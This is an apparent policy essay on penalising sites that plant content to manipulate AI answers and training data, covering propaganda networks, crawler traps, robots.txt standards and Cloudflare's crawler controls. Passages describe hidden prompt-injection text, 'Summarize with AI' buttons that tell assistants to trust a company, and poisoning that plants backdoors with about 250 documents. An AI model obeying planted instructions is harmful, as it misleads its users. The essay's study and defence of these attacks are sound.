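| Truthful product page for chatbots | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No | No |
| Self-written "best of" list | Often | No | Perhaps | No | If it poses as independent |
| Text hidden from people | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No | Usually |
| Propaganda network | Probably | No | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Gibberish trap | Not always | Yes | No | Yes | Only from crawlers that ignore a refusal |
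| Sincere essays for future models | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

The Pravda network passes the search engine test that is easiest to automate, because its pages look the same to everyone. The essays and the product page are more clearly meant to change AI answers than the network is.

Asking about concealment also separates open propaganda from disguised propaganda. Russia's state broadcaster RT discloses its owner, so a developer can label its articles or leave them out. Maristany de las Casas found that ChatGPT cited an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes from a little-known Azerbaijani site that had reposted it. The article appeared alongside verified material in the list of sources, and nothing in the site's name connected it to RT. Only two links in the study led to the Pravda network, so an enforcer that concentrated on Pravda would have missed most of the Russian state material.

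The drawback is that concealment is hard to detect. It took a government agency to trace the Pravda network to its operators, and nobody will investigate every dubious list of accounting software that way. An enforcer would have to rely on clues such as copied text, shared ownership and authors who don't appear to exist.

### Hidden text

The rule against hidden text applies fairly well to AI systems. If the bicycle shop writes "the best repair shop in town" in white letters on a white background, a chatbot may read the claim even though customers can't see it. The shop could also hide an instruction telling AI systems to recommend it and ignore its rivals, which security researchers call prompt injection. This is worse than a hidden boast because the text is meant to take control of the system that reads it.

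However, honest sites also contain text meant only for software, such as prices in a format that programs can read. A shop can give a chatbot the price of a bike in its code without deceiving anybody, as long as it charges customers the same price. For AI systems, checking whether hidden text agrees with the visible page therefore makes more sense than forbidding hidden text.

### Traps for crawlers

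Some site owners retaliate by feeding gibberish to crawlers that ignore their refusals. The bicycle shop could fill a folder with machine-written nonsense, use robots.txt to forbid crawlers from entering it, and link to it only where no customer would click. People and crawlers would see different things, the pages would be worthless to readers, and there would be thousands of them, so by those three tests the trap would be worse than the Pravda network.

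The owner's purpose may still be defensible. A crawler that obeys robots.txt never enters the folder, so the trap catches only crawlers that ignore a public notice. It is hard to call this deceiving the developer. An owner who forgets to disallow the folder in robots.txt has a weaker defense, because the trap will also catch well-behaved search crawlers. Google tells sites that host mass-produced, worthless pages to exclude them from Search.

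An owner who wants to damage the model is also harder to defend than one who only wants to waste the crawler's time, because the model's users haven't ignored anyone's refusal. Random nonsense would probably do little damage. The models in Souly and colleagues' study wrote normally unless a prompt contained the chosen phrase, and developers can filter out obvious gibberish. An owner who only wants to waste a crawler's time could use accurate text unrelated to the site, which would be safer for everyone else.

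### Writing for future models

Developers train models on personal websites and blog posts, and some authors now write partly in the hope that future models will learn from their work. An essay arguing for better treatment of farm animals might slightly change how a later model discusses the subject, and its author may openly say that this is a goal. A rule that treated any attempt to influence AI systems as manipulation would cover this essay as well as counterfeit pages.

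John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, described a similar aim in January 2025, when he told a round table that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". He complained that existing models had learned from Western media. A Russian author who argued her country's case in signed essays would be doing nothing wrong, and a model trained on them might give a better account of the dispute. NewsGuard objects that Dougan used fake local news sites and fabricated whistleblowers, and spread each story through many channels to hide where it came from.

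Sincerity doesn't rule out manipulation either. If the animal essay's author posted it under forty invented names, she would make one person's opinion look like that of forty people, even if she believed every word.

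## What AI developers can withhold from a website

Even a developer that could recognise every disguised page would need something to take away from its publisher. Google could take away search visitors. Under Premise B, a developer gathering training data has nothing comparable, but the large developers also run chatbots that cite pages and send readers to them, and some pay publishers. A developer could leave a site out of its training data, stop citing it, send it fewer visitors, end its licence payments or damage its reputation. The force of each threat depends heavily on the site.

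### A place in the training data

Many publishers want AI developers to stop crawling their sites. BuzzStream, which sells publicity software, checked the robots.txt files of the 50 largest news sites in Britain and the 50 largest in the United States. Search Engine Journal reports that 62% blocked OpenAI's GPTBot and 69% blocked Anthropic's ClaudeBot. The Telegraph's SEO director told BuzzStream that publishers block these crawlers because there is "almost no value exchange".

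Popular sites of other kinds show a similar preference. *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), from the SEO tools company SEOmator, uses a scan of 4,367 robots.txt files by Cloudflare, which carries traffic for over a fifth of the web. In the scan, 639 files refused GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and 363 allowed it. For OpenAI's search crawler, 292 refused and 332 allowed it. Most files named neither crawler, but owners who wrote rules tended to treat training as harmful to them and search as beneficial.

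Some people want to be in the training data, including companies that hope future models will know their products. Excluding their sites would hurt them less than it seems, because a model can still learn about a bicycle shop from reviews and local news. The shop's owner would also struggle to notice the exclusion, because it wouldn't make visitors disappear within days, as losing a Google ranking does.

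### Visitors from chatbots

Cloudflare publishes a measure of what AI companies give back. Belson and Rhea, in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*, explain that it divides the pages a company's crawlers fetch by the page visits that arrive from that company's own site. If a crawler fetches 1,000 pages from the bicycle shop and the company's chatbot sends two customers, the ratio is 500. SEOmator collected the monthly figures:

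| Company | Pages crawled per visitor sent, January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 111 | 4,049 |
| Google | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The ratio depends as much on how heavily a company crawls as on how many visitors it sends. Perplexity's rose mainly because it crawled far more. Anthropic's had already fallen from 286,000 crawls per visitor in January 2025 to 38,000 that July, according to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*, and SEOmator attributes the later improvement to Claude linking to its sources more. PPC Land notes that training brings sites no visitors, so companies that train heavily have higher ratios. At the extreme, TechRadar's *Meta’s AI bots drain publisher pockets with 9 billion Q2 2026 requests* reports that Meta's bots sent sites no visitors that quarter, so Meta has none to withhold.

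The figure for OpenAI is unreliable. Cloudflare can count a visit only if the visitor's browser sends the address of the site they came from, and visits from some companies' apps never include that address. In October 2026, visits from ChatGPT largely stopped including it too. On SEOmator's own website, 149 of 274 visits from ChatGPT included it in the week of 13 September, and 3 of 601 did in the week of 18 October. SEOmator could still recognise the visits because OpenAI adds a tag to its links. This is only one website, but the timing matches a sudden jump in OpenAI's ratio across Cloudflare's network.

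The share of a site's visitors who come from chatbots is a better guide to what the site could lose. *Explaining AI referral traffic* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the SEO company Ahrefs found ChatGPT sent 0.21% of visits and Google nearly 40%. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* reports that all chatbots combined account for under 1% of page views on the publishers' sites Chartbeat measures, although visits from ChatGPT had more than tripled in a year.

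OpenAI says that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search-like questions as Google (Southern, 2026, *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*). If Ahrefs' figures are typical, Google sends websites about 190 times as many visitors as ChatGPT does, so a Google search produces nearly forty times as many visits as a question to ChatGPT. The two companies count differently, and the true gap could easily be half or double that. It would still be large, presumably because most people who get an answer from a chatbot don't go on to read its sources.

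The few visitors that AI services send are also unevenly spread. Jarboe (2026), in *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top*, reports Similarweb's estimate that 95% of the clicks leaving ChatGPT go to a handful of sites, so a typical site has even less to lose than the averages suggest. However, these visitors seem unusually keen. Microsoft Clarity's *AI Traffic Converts at 3x the Rate of Other Channels (Study)*, which covers over 1,200 publisher and news sites, found that visitors from AI services were about three times as likely as others to do what the site wanted, such as signing up, but tripling the 0.21% figure to account for this still gives well under 1%.

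AI developers can change how much traffic they send to websites. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Referral Traffic Near Triples Overnight* describes a jump in referrals after 7 May 2026, when about 60% of the visitors ChatGPT sent began landing on homepages. Such a sudden change probably came from how OpenAI displays links. If so, OpenAI could send websites more traffic by linking more generously, which would give it more to withhold, though its users might not like being sent elsewhere.

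### Being named in an answer

A citation may help a site even if nobody clicks on it, because the reader sees the name. Bing now tells owners how often AI answers cite their sites (Microsoft Bing, *Introducing AI Performance in Bing Webmaster Tools Public Preview*). That makes withholding citations a more credible threat, since owners can see their citation count fall. Owners have a harder time finding out what earns a citation or a visit. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) refers to an earlier trial on one small site that changed some content and left part of the domain alone for comparison. Visits from ChatGPT rose, but the researchers couldn't conclude that their changes were the reason.

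Developers may also find it difficult to withhold citations completely. BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often* found that AI systems still cited publishers that block crawlers. It considered whether crawlers had collected the pages before the block, but only 15% of the cited articles were older than ChatGPT. Part of the explanation may be that chatbots learn about pages from third parties. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* says that its ChatGPT Atlas browser may show the title and link of a page that OpenAI's crawler is not allowed to read, if another search provider supplies the address.

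### Publishers that blocked AI crawlers

A publisher that blocks AI crawlers gives up roughly what a developer might withhold as a penalty, so its later traffic gives some idea of how much the penalty would hurt. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2025) studied 30 large newspapers, 24 of which blocked at least one AI crawler, mostly in the second half of 2023. They compared the change in each blocker's weekly visits with the change over the same weeks at newspapers that had not yet blocked a crawler or never did.

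In the six weeks after a newspaper's block, its visits fell by about 7% relative to the other newspapers. Zhao and Berman got similar results from three sources of traffic data, one of which recorded the browsing of a panel of American households, so the drop was probably not just in bot visits. Only the estimate from the largest source was clearly different from zero, with a plausible range of about 1% to 13%. The blockers' traffic had not been diverging from the others' before the blocks, and 19 of the 24 blockers changed nothing else in their robots.txt around that time.

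After about twenty weeks Zhao and Berman could no longer distinguish the effect from zero, and they found no drop among news sites ranked 101st to 500th by traffic. They suspect that chatbots mentioned the blocking sites less, so fewer people thought of visiting them directly. The timing fits this explanation poorly. Blocking a crawler does not remove a newspaper from a model that has already learned from it, so a change within six weeks would have to come from chatbots that searched the web, and those sent publishers few readers in 2023.

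Later evidence suggests a smaller effect. Playwire's *The Real Cost of Blocking AI* reports a comparison by Raptive, which manages advertising for more than 6,000 sites. Between June 2024 and May 2025, Raptive saw no statistically significant difference in traffic between its sites that blocked AI bots and those that didn't. Those sites are mostly much smaller than the newspapers, so the two findings may both be correct. For comparison, KinderStart, the parenting directory that sued Google, said it lost at least 70% of its traffic when Google demoted it.

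### Payments and reputation

Licence payments are the largest thing a developer can withhold from the publishers it pays. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. The payments appear to buy cooperation. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) lists The Wall Street Journal, The Times, Bild and Le Monde among the newspapers that admit OpenAI's crawlers and refuse others because of such deals. A contract can also define what counts as a breach, so the developer doesn't need a public rule against planted content. But developers sign these contracts with well-known publishers, who would seldom risk them for planted advertising. Developers don't license content from throwaway sites, so they have no payments to withhold from them.

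A new payment scheme may give smaller sites something to lose. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that it would move from charging AI companies for each page they crawl to paying publishers whose pages contribute to an answer, PPC Land reports. If the bicycle shop earned £50 a month this way, losing that income would matter a little. The payments would also encourage other people to write pages solely for AI systems to use, much as Google's advertisements once paid for sites full of copied articles.

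A developer could also damage a site's reputation, for instance by having its chatbot warn users that a shop has published fake reviews. A retailer would hate this, but how much it would hurt is unknown. Chatbots have a poor record of describing publishers accurately. In 2024 the Tow Center, a journalism research group, tested ChatGPT with material from twenty publishers and concluded that publishers risked misattribution whether or not they let OpenAI's crawlers in, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Newer systems may be better at this, but users have less reason to trust a warning if the chatbot might be confusing one site with another.

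### Four sites and one rule

Suppose developers catch three in ten of the sites that plant content, so p is 0.3 in the condition p × L > G. The amounts below are invented, except for the propaganda site's loss, which has some basis in fact.

| Site | Gain from breaking the rule | Loss if caught | 0.3 × loss | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established retailer | £100,000 | £1,000,000 | £300,000 | Complies |
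| Throwaway site | £2,000 | £100 | £30 | Plants content |
| Propaganda site | Influence, which is hard to price | About £200 | £60 | Plants content |
| Publisher that wants out | Minus £1,000 | Minus £5,000 | Minus £1,500 | May break the rule on purpose |

The propaganda site is modelled on the English-language site in the Pravda network that averaged 955 visitors a month. At 2.3 cents a visit, a 2011 estimate for ad-filled sites, those visitors would be worth about $22 a month, or roughly £200 a year. Losing £60 would not stop a government that pays for millions of articles.

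Both numbers in the last row are negative. The publisher objects to AI companies using its work, and would be £5,000 better off if they all left it alone. It could spend £1,000 on a trap full of gibberish, hoping that developers would then exclude the publisher. With a three in ten chance of success, the trap has an expected value of £1,500, which is more than it costs. A refusal in robots.txt would be cheaper if the crawlers obeyed it, but the example shows how a penalty can encourage the behaviour it is meant to punish.

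The £1,000,000 the retailer could lose depends on who punishes it. Suppose that is the value of a year's visitors from Google. On Ahrefs' figures, a year's visitors from ChatGPT would be worth about £5,000, or £16,000 if each is worth three times as much as one from Google. An expected loss of under £5,000 won't stop the retailer from pursuing £100,000.

A planted page works on every developer's chatbot at once, so the retailer gains from all of them, while each developer can withhold only the traffic it sends. A smaller penalty would be enough if the gain came only from ChatGPT's users, because the gain and the penalty would shrink together.

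### Published rules for AI answers

Chatbots that search the web choose which pages to use, so their developers can demote a site much as a search engine can. Premise B is therefore wrong about these chatbots. How much this matters depends partly on whether the developers have told site owners which practices they will punish.

Microsoft has the clearest rules. In February 2026 it rewrote its Bing guidelines to cover Copilot, its AI assistant. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* (2026) quotes the warning that sites that break the guidelines may have "reduced eligibility for grounding experiences", meaning AI answers based on retrieved pages. Bing's old rule against keyword stuffing now also covers text engineered to trigger citations, and Search Engine Journal reports a new section on prompt injection and other ways of manipulating AI systems.

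Under the same guidelines, an owner can choose to keep a page out of Copilot's answers by adding a `NOARCHIVE` tag. Microsoft therefore threatens some sites with the same exclusion that it offers to others on request.

OpenAI has published less. Its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says ChatGPT's search features choose results by relevance, recency and what the user seems to want. OpenAI may block results, mainly because they are illegal or harmful, and a site's owner can appeal by email. Neither this document nor OpenAI's advice to publishers has a rule against manipulating answers. A company selling supplements could read both and reasonably conclude that it was allowed to rank itself first on its own blog. Perplexity seems to have published nothing comparable for site owners.

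AI developers can demote websites without publishing any rules. OpenAI's systems may already ignore a lot of junk, and when OpenAI uses another company's search results, that company's ranking influences the order in which ChatGPT lists its additional sources. A site that Bing demotes might therefore become less visible in ChatGPT. But site owners can't obey a rule they haven't been told about, so unannounced demotion mostly filters out sites and does little to change how owners behave.

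Google has said since May 2026 that its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers. PPC Land (2026) warns that enforcement may take years, since Google first penalised bought links by hand, launched Penguin in 2012 and only began using its machine-learning system against link spam in December 2022. Unearned praise in plain text may be harder to detect than a bought link, because software has no link to follow.

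### Google's double position

Google is the exception to almost everything above, because it runs both the leading search engine and some of the most widely used AI answers. It supplied 91% of the referrals Cloudflare counted in October 2026. A site that plants content for Google's AI Overviews also risks its ordinary search ranking, and that threat is large enough to deter the retailer in the example.

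Google's position in search also helps it collect data, because a website that refuses Googlebot gives up search visitors. Weiss and colleagues estimate that, as a result, Google sees about twice as much of the web as the leading AI companies. Cloudflare is not a neutral source, since it sells tools for controlling crawlers and has campaigned against Google's arrangement, but websites do face this tradeoff.

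In Britain, the CMA's order stops Google from demoting sites for opting out of its AI search features, but Google can still demote sites for trying to deceive those features.

Google's leverage may also be shrinking, partly through its own doing. The publisher Ziff Davis reported that visits from Google's unpaid results had fallen by about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). Across Chartbeat's network, page views from Google Search fell by 34% in the year to December 2025, with small sites losing 60% and large ones 22%. AI Overviews are one likely reason. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) cites an estimate that they cut traffic to the Wikipedia articles they affected by about 15%. Another likely reason is that people search elsewhere. *ChatGPT Access Tied To 9% Drop In Traditional Search* (Southern, 2026) describes a study that linked wider access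 to ChatGPT's search features with a 9% fall in traditional searches.

If the retailer's visitors from Google fell by 37%, the threatened loss would drop to £630,000, and 0.3 × £630,000 is £189,000, still above the £100,000 gain. The threat would stop working only if Google sent about two thirds fewer visitors. Smaller firms are closer to that point, since many have already lost more than half of their visitors from Google.

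When Google answers a question on its own page, an honest site loses a visitor, but a false claim in the answer still reaches the reader. So a penalty could take fewer visitors from a site while the gain from planting content stays the same. This did not happen in ordinary search, because spammers also needed people to click through to their sites.

### Filtering planted content out

Developers can also make planted content useless without punishing anybody. They usually clean the pages their crawlers collect before training a model on them. They can drop whole sites by name, as the developers of the TildeOpen model did with the Pravda network, or use software to score each page and discard those that look like gibberish or advertising. They also remove duplicates, commonly by cutting every page into short, overlapping runs of words, finding pages that share most of them, and keeping one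 copy.

Removing duplicates works well against a network that reposts the same articles on 150 sites, because the copies count only once. It works less well against someone who has an AI model write the same claim in a thousand different ways. If a filter catches 95% of harmful documents, an attacker who needs 250 in the data, the number Souly and colleagues needed, has to publish 5,000, which takes a little more time and hardly any more money. This assumes the filter judges each page separately. A filter that recognises the source and discards everything from it would stop the attack however many pages there were.

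The same approach protects chatbots when they read pages live. Microsoft found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which told a user's AI assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) reports that Microsoft added protections to Copilot in response. The protections reduce what a company can gain from the trick, but a company that tries it loses little more than the effort of adding a button.

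Filtering has the same strength and weakness as ignoring bought links. The bicycle shop loses almost nothing if a filter wrongly removes its guide, but spammers can keep trying, so the developer has to catch every attempt.

### Correcting a trained model

A search engine can correct most mistakes fairly quickly. Once Google recognises a spam site, it can rank it lower for the next person who searches. AI systems that retrieve web pages live are about as flexible. OpenAI says its search systems take about 24 hours to adjust when a site changes its robots.txt file, so there is no obvious technical reason for a demotion to take much longer.

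A trained model is harder to fix because no part of it corresponds to a particular page. The planted page and millions of others each slightly changed many of the model's internal numbers. To remove the planted page's influence completely, a developer has to retrain the model without it, at great expense. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about personal data. When people ask a company to delete their data, the request has little effect on an existing model unless somebody forces the company to retrain or delete it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete customers' photos along with the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

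Developers have cheaper partial remedies. They can train the model further on accurate material, which gradually weakened the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiment. They can also let the chatbot check current pages before it answers, or block answers on a particular subject. Each remedy requires them to know about the problem, and a false claim about an obscure company may go unnoticed for as long as the model is in use. Developers also cannot change copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

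The delay makes planting false claims in training data more profitable once it works. Suppose a false claim earns £500 a month. If Google acts against it in search after a week, it will have earned about £115. In a model that stays in use for a year, it earns £6,000, and a later penalty recovers none of that money.

But the delay also discourages people in a hurry. Someone who plants a claim has to wait months for the next model, and can't easily tell whether the claim got through the filters or had any effect. A shop that wants to sell folding bikes this summer would do better to aim at live retrieval, as Thomas Germain's hot-dog article did. The delay matters less to a state propagandist, who can wait and doesn't need to show a profit.

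### What sites can withhold from developers

Developers depend on websites too. Vincent and colleagues define data leverage as the power that people gain because technology companies need the data those people produce. They describe three ways to use it: withholding or deleting data (a data strike), supplying data that makes a system worse (data poisoning), and giving data to a competitor to help it.

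Vincent and colleagues were mostly thinking about the users of online services, but publishers now use versions of all three tactics. Blocking crawlers is a data strike. Trapping crawlers in pages of gibberish is a crude attempt at data poisoning. Newspapers that admit OpenAI's crawlers and block its rivals' are helping one competitor, though for a fee.

A single site rarely has much leverage, because each extra page usually improves a model less than the one before. OpenAI would lose little if the bicycle shop withdrew its guide to straightening wheels, since hundreds of others give much the same advice. *When Search Eats the Web* cites research in which refusals by publishers did not make AI answers worse on general knowledge, but refusals by the major publishers did make them worse in specialised fields. It also reports that about a quarter of the thousand most popular sites restrict AI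 crawlers, compared with a tenth of the top million.

That puts the power with publishers who have something scarce, or with groups that can act together. Acting together is difficult because a newspaper that joins a strike may lose some visitors, as Zhao and Berman found, while those that stay out still benefit from any better terms the strikers win. Weiss and colleagues argue that control over crawling has already led to better deals, but concede that licensing is unlikely to make up fully for the visitors and advertising publishers have lost.

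Developers are often least willing to penalise the sites with the most to lose, because they need those sites. If a financial newspaper with a licence deal started renting out pages to promote dubious investments, dropping the whole paper would make the chatbot's answers about the economy worse. The developer would probably ignore the rented pages and keep the rest, much as Google now treats rented sections separately in Europe.

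Strikes may also make planting easier. *When Search Eats the Web* is mainly a theoretical model, in which the best publishers leave first because they have other ways to earn money, and the pages that remain get worse. Fewer reliable pages would leave more data voids for propagandists to fill. This would be more worrying if unreliable sites were also consistently easier to crawl, but by at least one measure they don't seem to be. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) requested pages under the name ClaudeBot, and 25.6% of the misinformation sites appeared to block the request, compared with 24.8% of the reputable news sites. Some misinformation sites probably depend on advertising and need human readers as much as newspapers do, and others may use a hosting company that blocks AI crawlers for them.

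## Who could make AI crawlers respect a site's refusal

A publishers' strike works only if crawlers stay away from the sites that join it. A crawler that ignores a refusal in robots.txt still gets the pages, and its operator rarely faces a penalty. Somebody would have to impose one. Whether an enforcer could do this depends on how well it can identify the crawlers at fault, what it can withhold, and from whom. An enforcer strong enough to succeed could also make mistakes or favour its friends, so it matters who checks its decisions.

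| Candidate | Can it identify offenders? | What it can withhold | From whom | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | No | Nothing | Nobody | Its participants |
| Network operator | Often, at the moment of crawling | Access to its customers' sites | Any crawler it recognises | Customers and competitors |
| Licensing collective | Rarely without help | Permission to use its members' work | Developers who think they need permission | Its members |
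| Court | Yes, once somebody sues | Money, and sometimes the model | Developers within its jurisdiction | Higher courts |
| Regulator | Yes, if it can demand records | Money, through fines | Companies the law covers | Courts |

### A vocabulary for refusals

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the robots.txt conventions as a formal protocol, set up its AI Preferences working group in January 2025. Robots.txt governs whether a crawler may fetch a page. The group wants owners to be able to state what may happen to the page afterwards. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, the group's draft of September 2026, define three uses:

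- **AI training** means using a page to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model.
- **AI use** means giving such a model a page that the user did not supply directly, as happens in retrieval.
- **Search** means choosing pages and sending people to them, with a link and excerpts that help people judge whether a result is relevant. Summaries don't count.

The bicycle shop could refuse training and allow search by publishing `train-ai=n, search=y`. This leaves its preference on AI use unknown, and Keller and Thomson take no position on what a developer should assume in that case. If two statements about the same page conflict, the refusal applies, but a licence the owner has signed would normally override it.

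The search category takes precedence over the other two. A search engine could therefore train a ranking model on the shop's guide, even though the shop had refused training, as long as it used the model only for search.

### Why the 2025 last call failed

The group originally aimed to finish in August 2025. After a two-day meeting that July, Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) reported that the general approach had held up and two issues remained. Open Future had reason to be optimistic, since it wrote the original proposal and one of its staff co-edits the vocabulary.

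In September the group issued a last call, a request for final objections before a draft moves on. Several participants objected to the whole design. The main reason, according to IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), is that AI is a technique, so refusing "AI" is something like refusing to let anyone process a page with the Python programming language. Search engines use AI throughout, and some of their operators told the group that they also train models while producing results. If the shop had refused AI, it might have accidentally removed itself from search.

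The chairs had believed the group was close to agreement. Many people had joined since then, and in slides for the next meeting, which the IETF published, the chairs admitted they had not realised how strong the disagreements were.

The group started again with categories based on purpose. IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated account of the November meetings, describes the group as "back to square one". Participants could not agree on a catch-all category called automated processing. Some publishers wanted it because they could not predict every future use of their work. Opponents warned that a site refusing all automated processing could also be refusing the screen readers and captioning tools that disabled people rely on.

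The group also missed its new deadline of August 2026. The September draft carries a notice that its contents do not reflect consensus. A second draft, on how to attach preferences to pages, had expired by July 2026, as IETF drafts do if nobody updates them for six months.

The group has still made some progress. Alissa Cooper, who runs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American research centre, writes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that the group has nearly settled its definition of training and provisionally agreed on most of its definition of search. She describes the debate over the AI use category as contentious and unfinished. That category matters most to publishers whose readers now get answers from chatbots. At the group's April meeting, participants complained that retrieval was replacing search traffic and that chatbots were attributing garbled recipes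 to the sites that published the originals.

### Why the group leaves enforcement out

The group's charter, on IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, excludes technical enforcement, methods for authenticating crawlers, registries of preferences, and auditing of AI training. Keller and Thomson add that recipients can choose whether to follow a preference. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a proposal to state that the aim is to make sure recipients understand a preference, without requiring them to comply.

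There are good reasons for this. The IETF cannot fine anyone, and copyright law differs between countries. Some participants also thought that weighing publishers' interests against those of readers, researchers and archives was a job for legislators. A strict rule written by engineers might stop a library from preserving a page whose owner wants it forgotten.

Leaving auditing out of a standard would do more harm than leaving out punishment. Anyone reading a server's logs can see whether a crawler fetched a forbidden page, but nobody outside the developer's company can see whether the page went into a training dataset. A standard that made refusals clear but gave outsiders no way to check compliance would mostly help developers who already wanted to comply.

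### One opt-out for four companies

The largest companies did not wait for the group. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would honour one shared refusal of AI training. An Anthropic engineer, Kevin Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, had submitted the design to the IETF that day. An owner writes an ordinary group in robots.txt, but names a purpose where a crawler's name would normally go. The bicycle shop could keep everything except its workshop pages out of training:

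```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /workshops/
```

Site owners would no longer have to add a line for every new crawler. The design is an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF, which receives over 1,000 such drafts a year, but Cooper thinks it could become the usual method because of who supports it.

| Company | When it will start | What a refusal covers |
|---|---|---|
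| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training; a separate control covers AI answers |
| Google | Early 2027 | Gemini training, and web pages used in Gemini's answers |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" from October 2026 | Training of its generative foundation models |
| Anthropic | No date, though work has begun | Training |

Owners' existing refusals do not automatically carry over. Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that a rule addressed to all crawlers with an asterisk does not count as a refusal of training. OpenAI promises in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that its existing controls will continue to work. But on 1 March 2027, a month after it adopts the new method, Microsoft will stop treating the `NOARCHIVE` tag as a refusal. An owner who used the tag and doesn't follow industry news will then lose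 a refusal that Microsoft had been honouring.

Google has started using the opt-out on its own pages. *Google blocks 41 AI crawlers from Maps in its own robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the opt-out covers GPTBot, ClaudeBot and 39 other crawlers, but not Google-Extended, which controls whether pages can be used for Gemini. Google presumably named the crawlers one by one because no company honours the shared signal yet. The list shows that Google also has data it would rather keep from competitors.

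Cooper mainly criticizes the companies for leaving out search. They could have given owners an equally simple way to allow search and refuse training, and the two companies that run nearly the whole search market had both signed up. The opt-out also does not affect Google's AI search features, because Google will treat it as equivalent to Google-Extended, which does not cover them (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Google-Extended*).

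The announcement resembles the nofollow agreement of 2005, but nofollow needed no cooperation from spammers because search engines controlled the benefit they wanted. This signal relies on AI companies to restrain their own behaviour, and it doesn't constrain developers that haven't promised to honour it. OpenAI calls the effort voluntary and encourages other providers to join.

### Canary strings

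Researchers who publish tests for AI models ask developers not to train on the tests, because a model's score means little if it has already seen the questions and answers. They mark each file with a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else, so that developers can leave out any document containing it.

The best-known string comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests that researchers led by Google released in the early 2020s. It can also be used for detection, because a model that can complete it has almost certainly trained on a page containing it. In 2023, OpenAI reported that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. The company excluded the test from its published results but suffered no other consequence.

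The bicycle shop could add a canary string to its guide. A developer that searched its collection for the string could then remove the page, even if the page had been copied to another site. Robots.txt cannot do that because it applies only to the site that hosts it. But the string is still a request, and a developer that ignores it can usually stop its model from reciting the string.

### Recognising a crawler

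Network operators such as Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly can enforce a site's refusal. They pass visitors' requests on to websites and block attacks, so they can stop a crawler before it reaches the site. They also have more leverage than a single site. A crawler that ignores one site's refusal risks losing only that site's pages, but one that Cloudflare blocks everywhere could lose access to over a fifth of the web.

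A site's operator first has to know who is crawling. Most crawlers announce their names, but any program can call itself Googlebot or an ordinary Chrome browser. Operators therefore compare a crawler's network address with lists that crawler companies publish. In a newer method, Web Bot Auth, the crawler signs each request with a secret key, and the site can check the signature with a public key. Both methods can confirm that a crawler is who it claims to be, but neither identifies a crawler that doesn't say whose it is.

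Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, shows that a network company can act immediately on its own conclusion about a crawler, without a neutral body deciding who is right. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that it had created new websites, forbidden all crawlers in robots.txt, and then asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity gave detailed answers. Cloudflare concluded that when it blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, the company used another one disguised as Chrome. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for another company's traffic and had misunderstood visits made on behalf of users.

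### Cloudflare's change of plan

Mixed-use crawlers are harder to deal with, even when they are identified, because a site that blocks one also loses its search visitors. On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare announced that it would block such crawlers anyway (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*). From 15 September, it would apply to each crawler the strictest rule for any of its purposes, so Googlebot, Microsoft's Bingbot and Apple's Applebot would lose access to sites that had chosen to block training.

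Cloudflare began to retreat on 21 August, when it released a tool that writes an owner's choices into robots.txt and offered a milder way to refuse training. On 15 September it completed the change. An owner can now choose among four settings for training crawlers:

- **Allow** admits them unless another rule stops them.
- **Disallow AI Training** publishes a refusal in robots.txt. It blocks crawlers that only gather training data, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, but lets approved mixed-use crawlers in for search.
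- **Block on pages with ads** keeps all of them, mixed-use crawlers included, off pages that carry advertisements.
- **Block** keeps all of them off the whole site.

Rijo reports that 17% of sites on Cloudflare block AI training and under 1% refuse search crawlers. Cloudflare turned the existing training blocks into the new robots.txt refusal, so those sites stayed in Google's search results.

The original plan would probably have hurt Cloudflare's customers more than Google. If 17% of the sites on Cloudflare's network, which has a fifth of the web, had blocked Googlebot, Google would have lost roughly 3.4% of the web's sites. Each of those sites would have lost all its visitors from Google. Some would have switched the setting off within a week, and others might have moved to a competitor.

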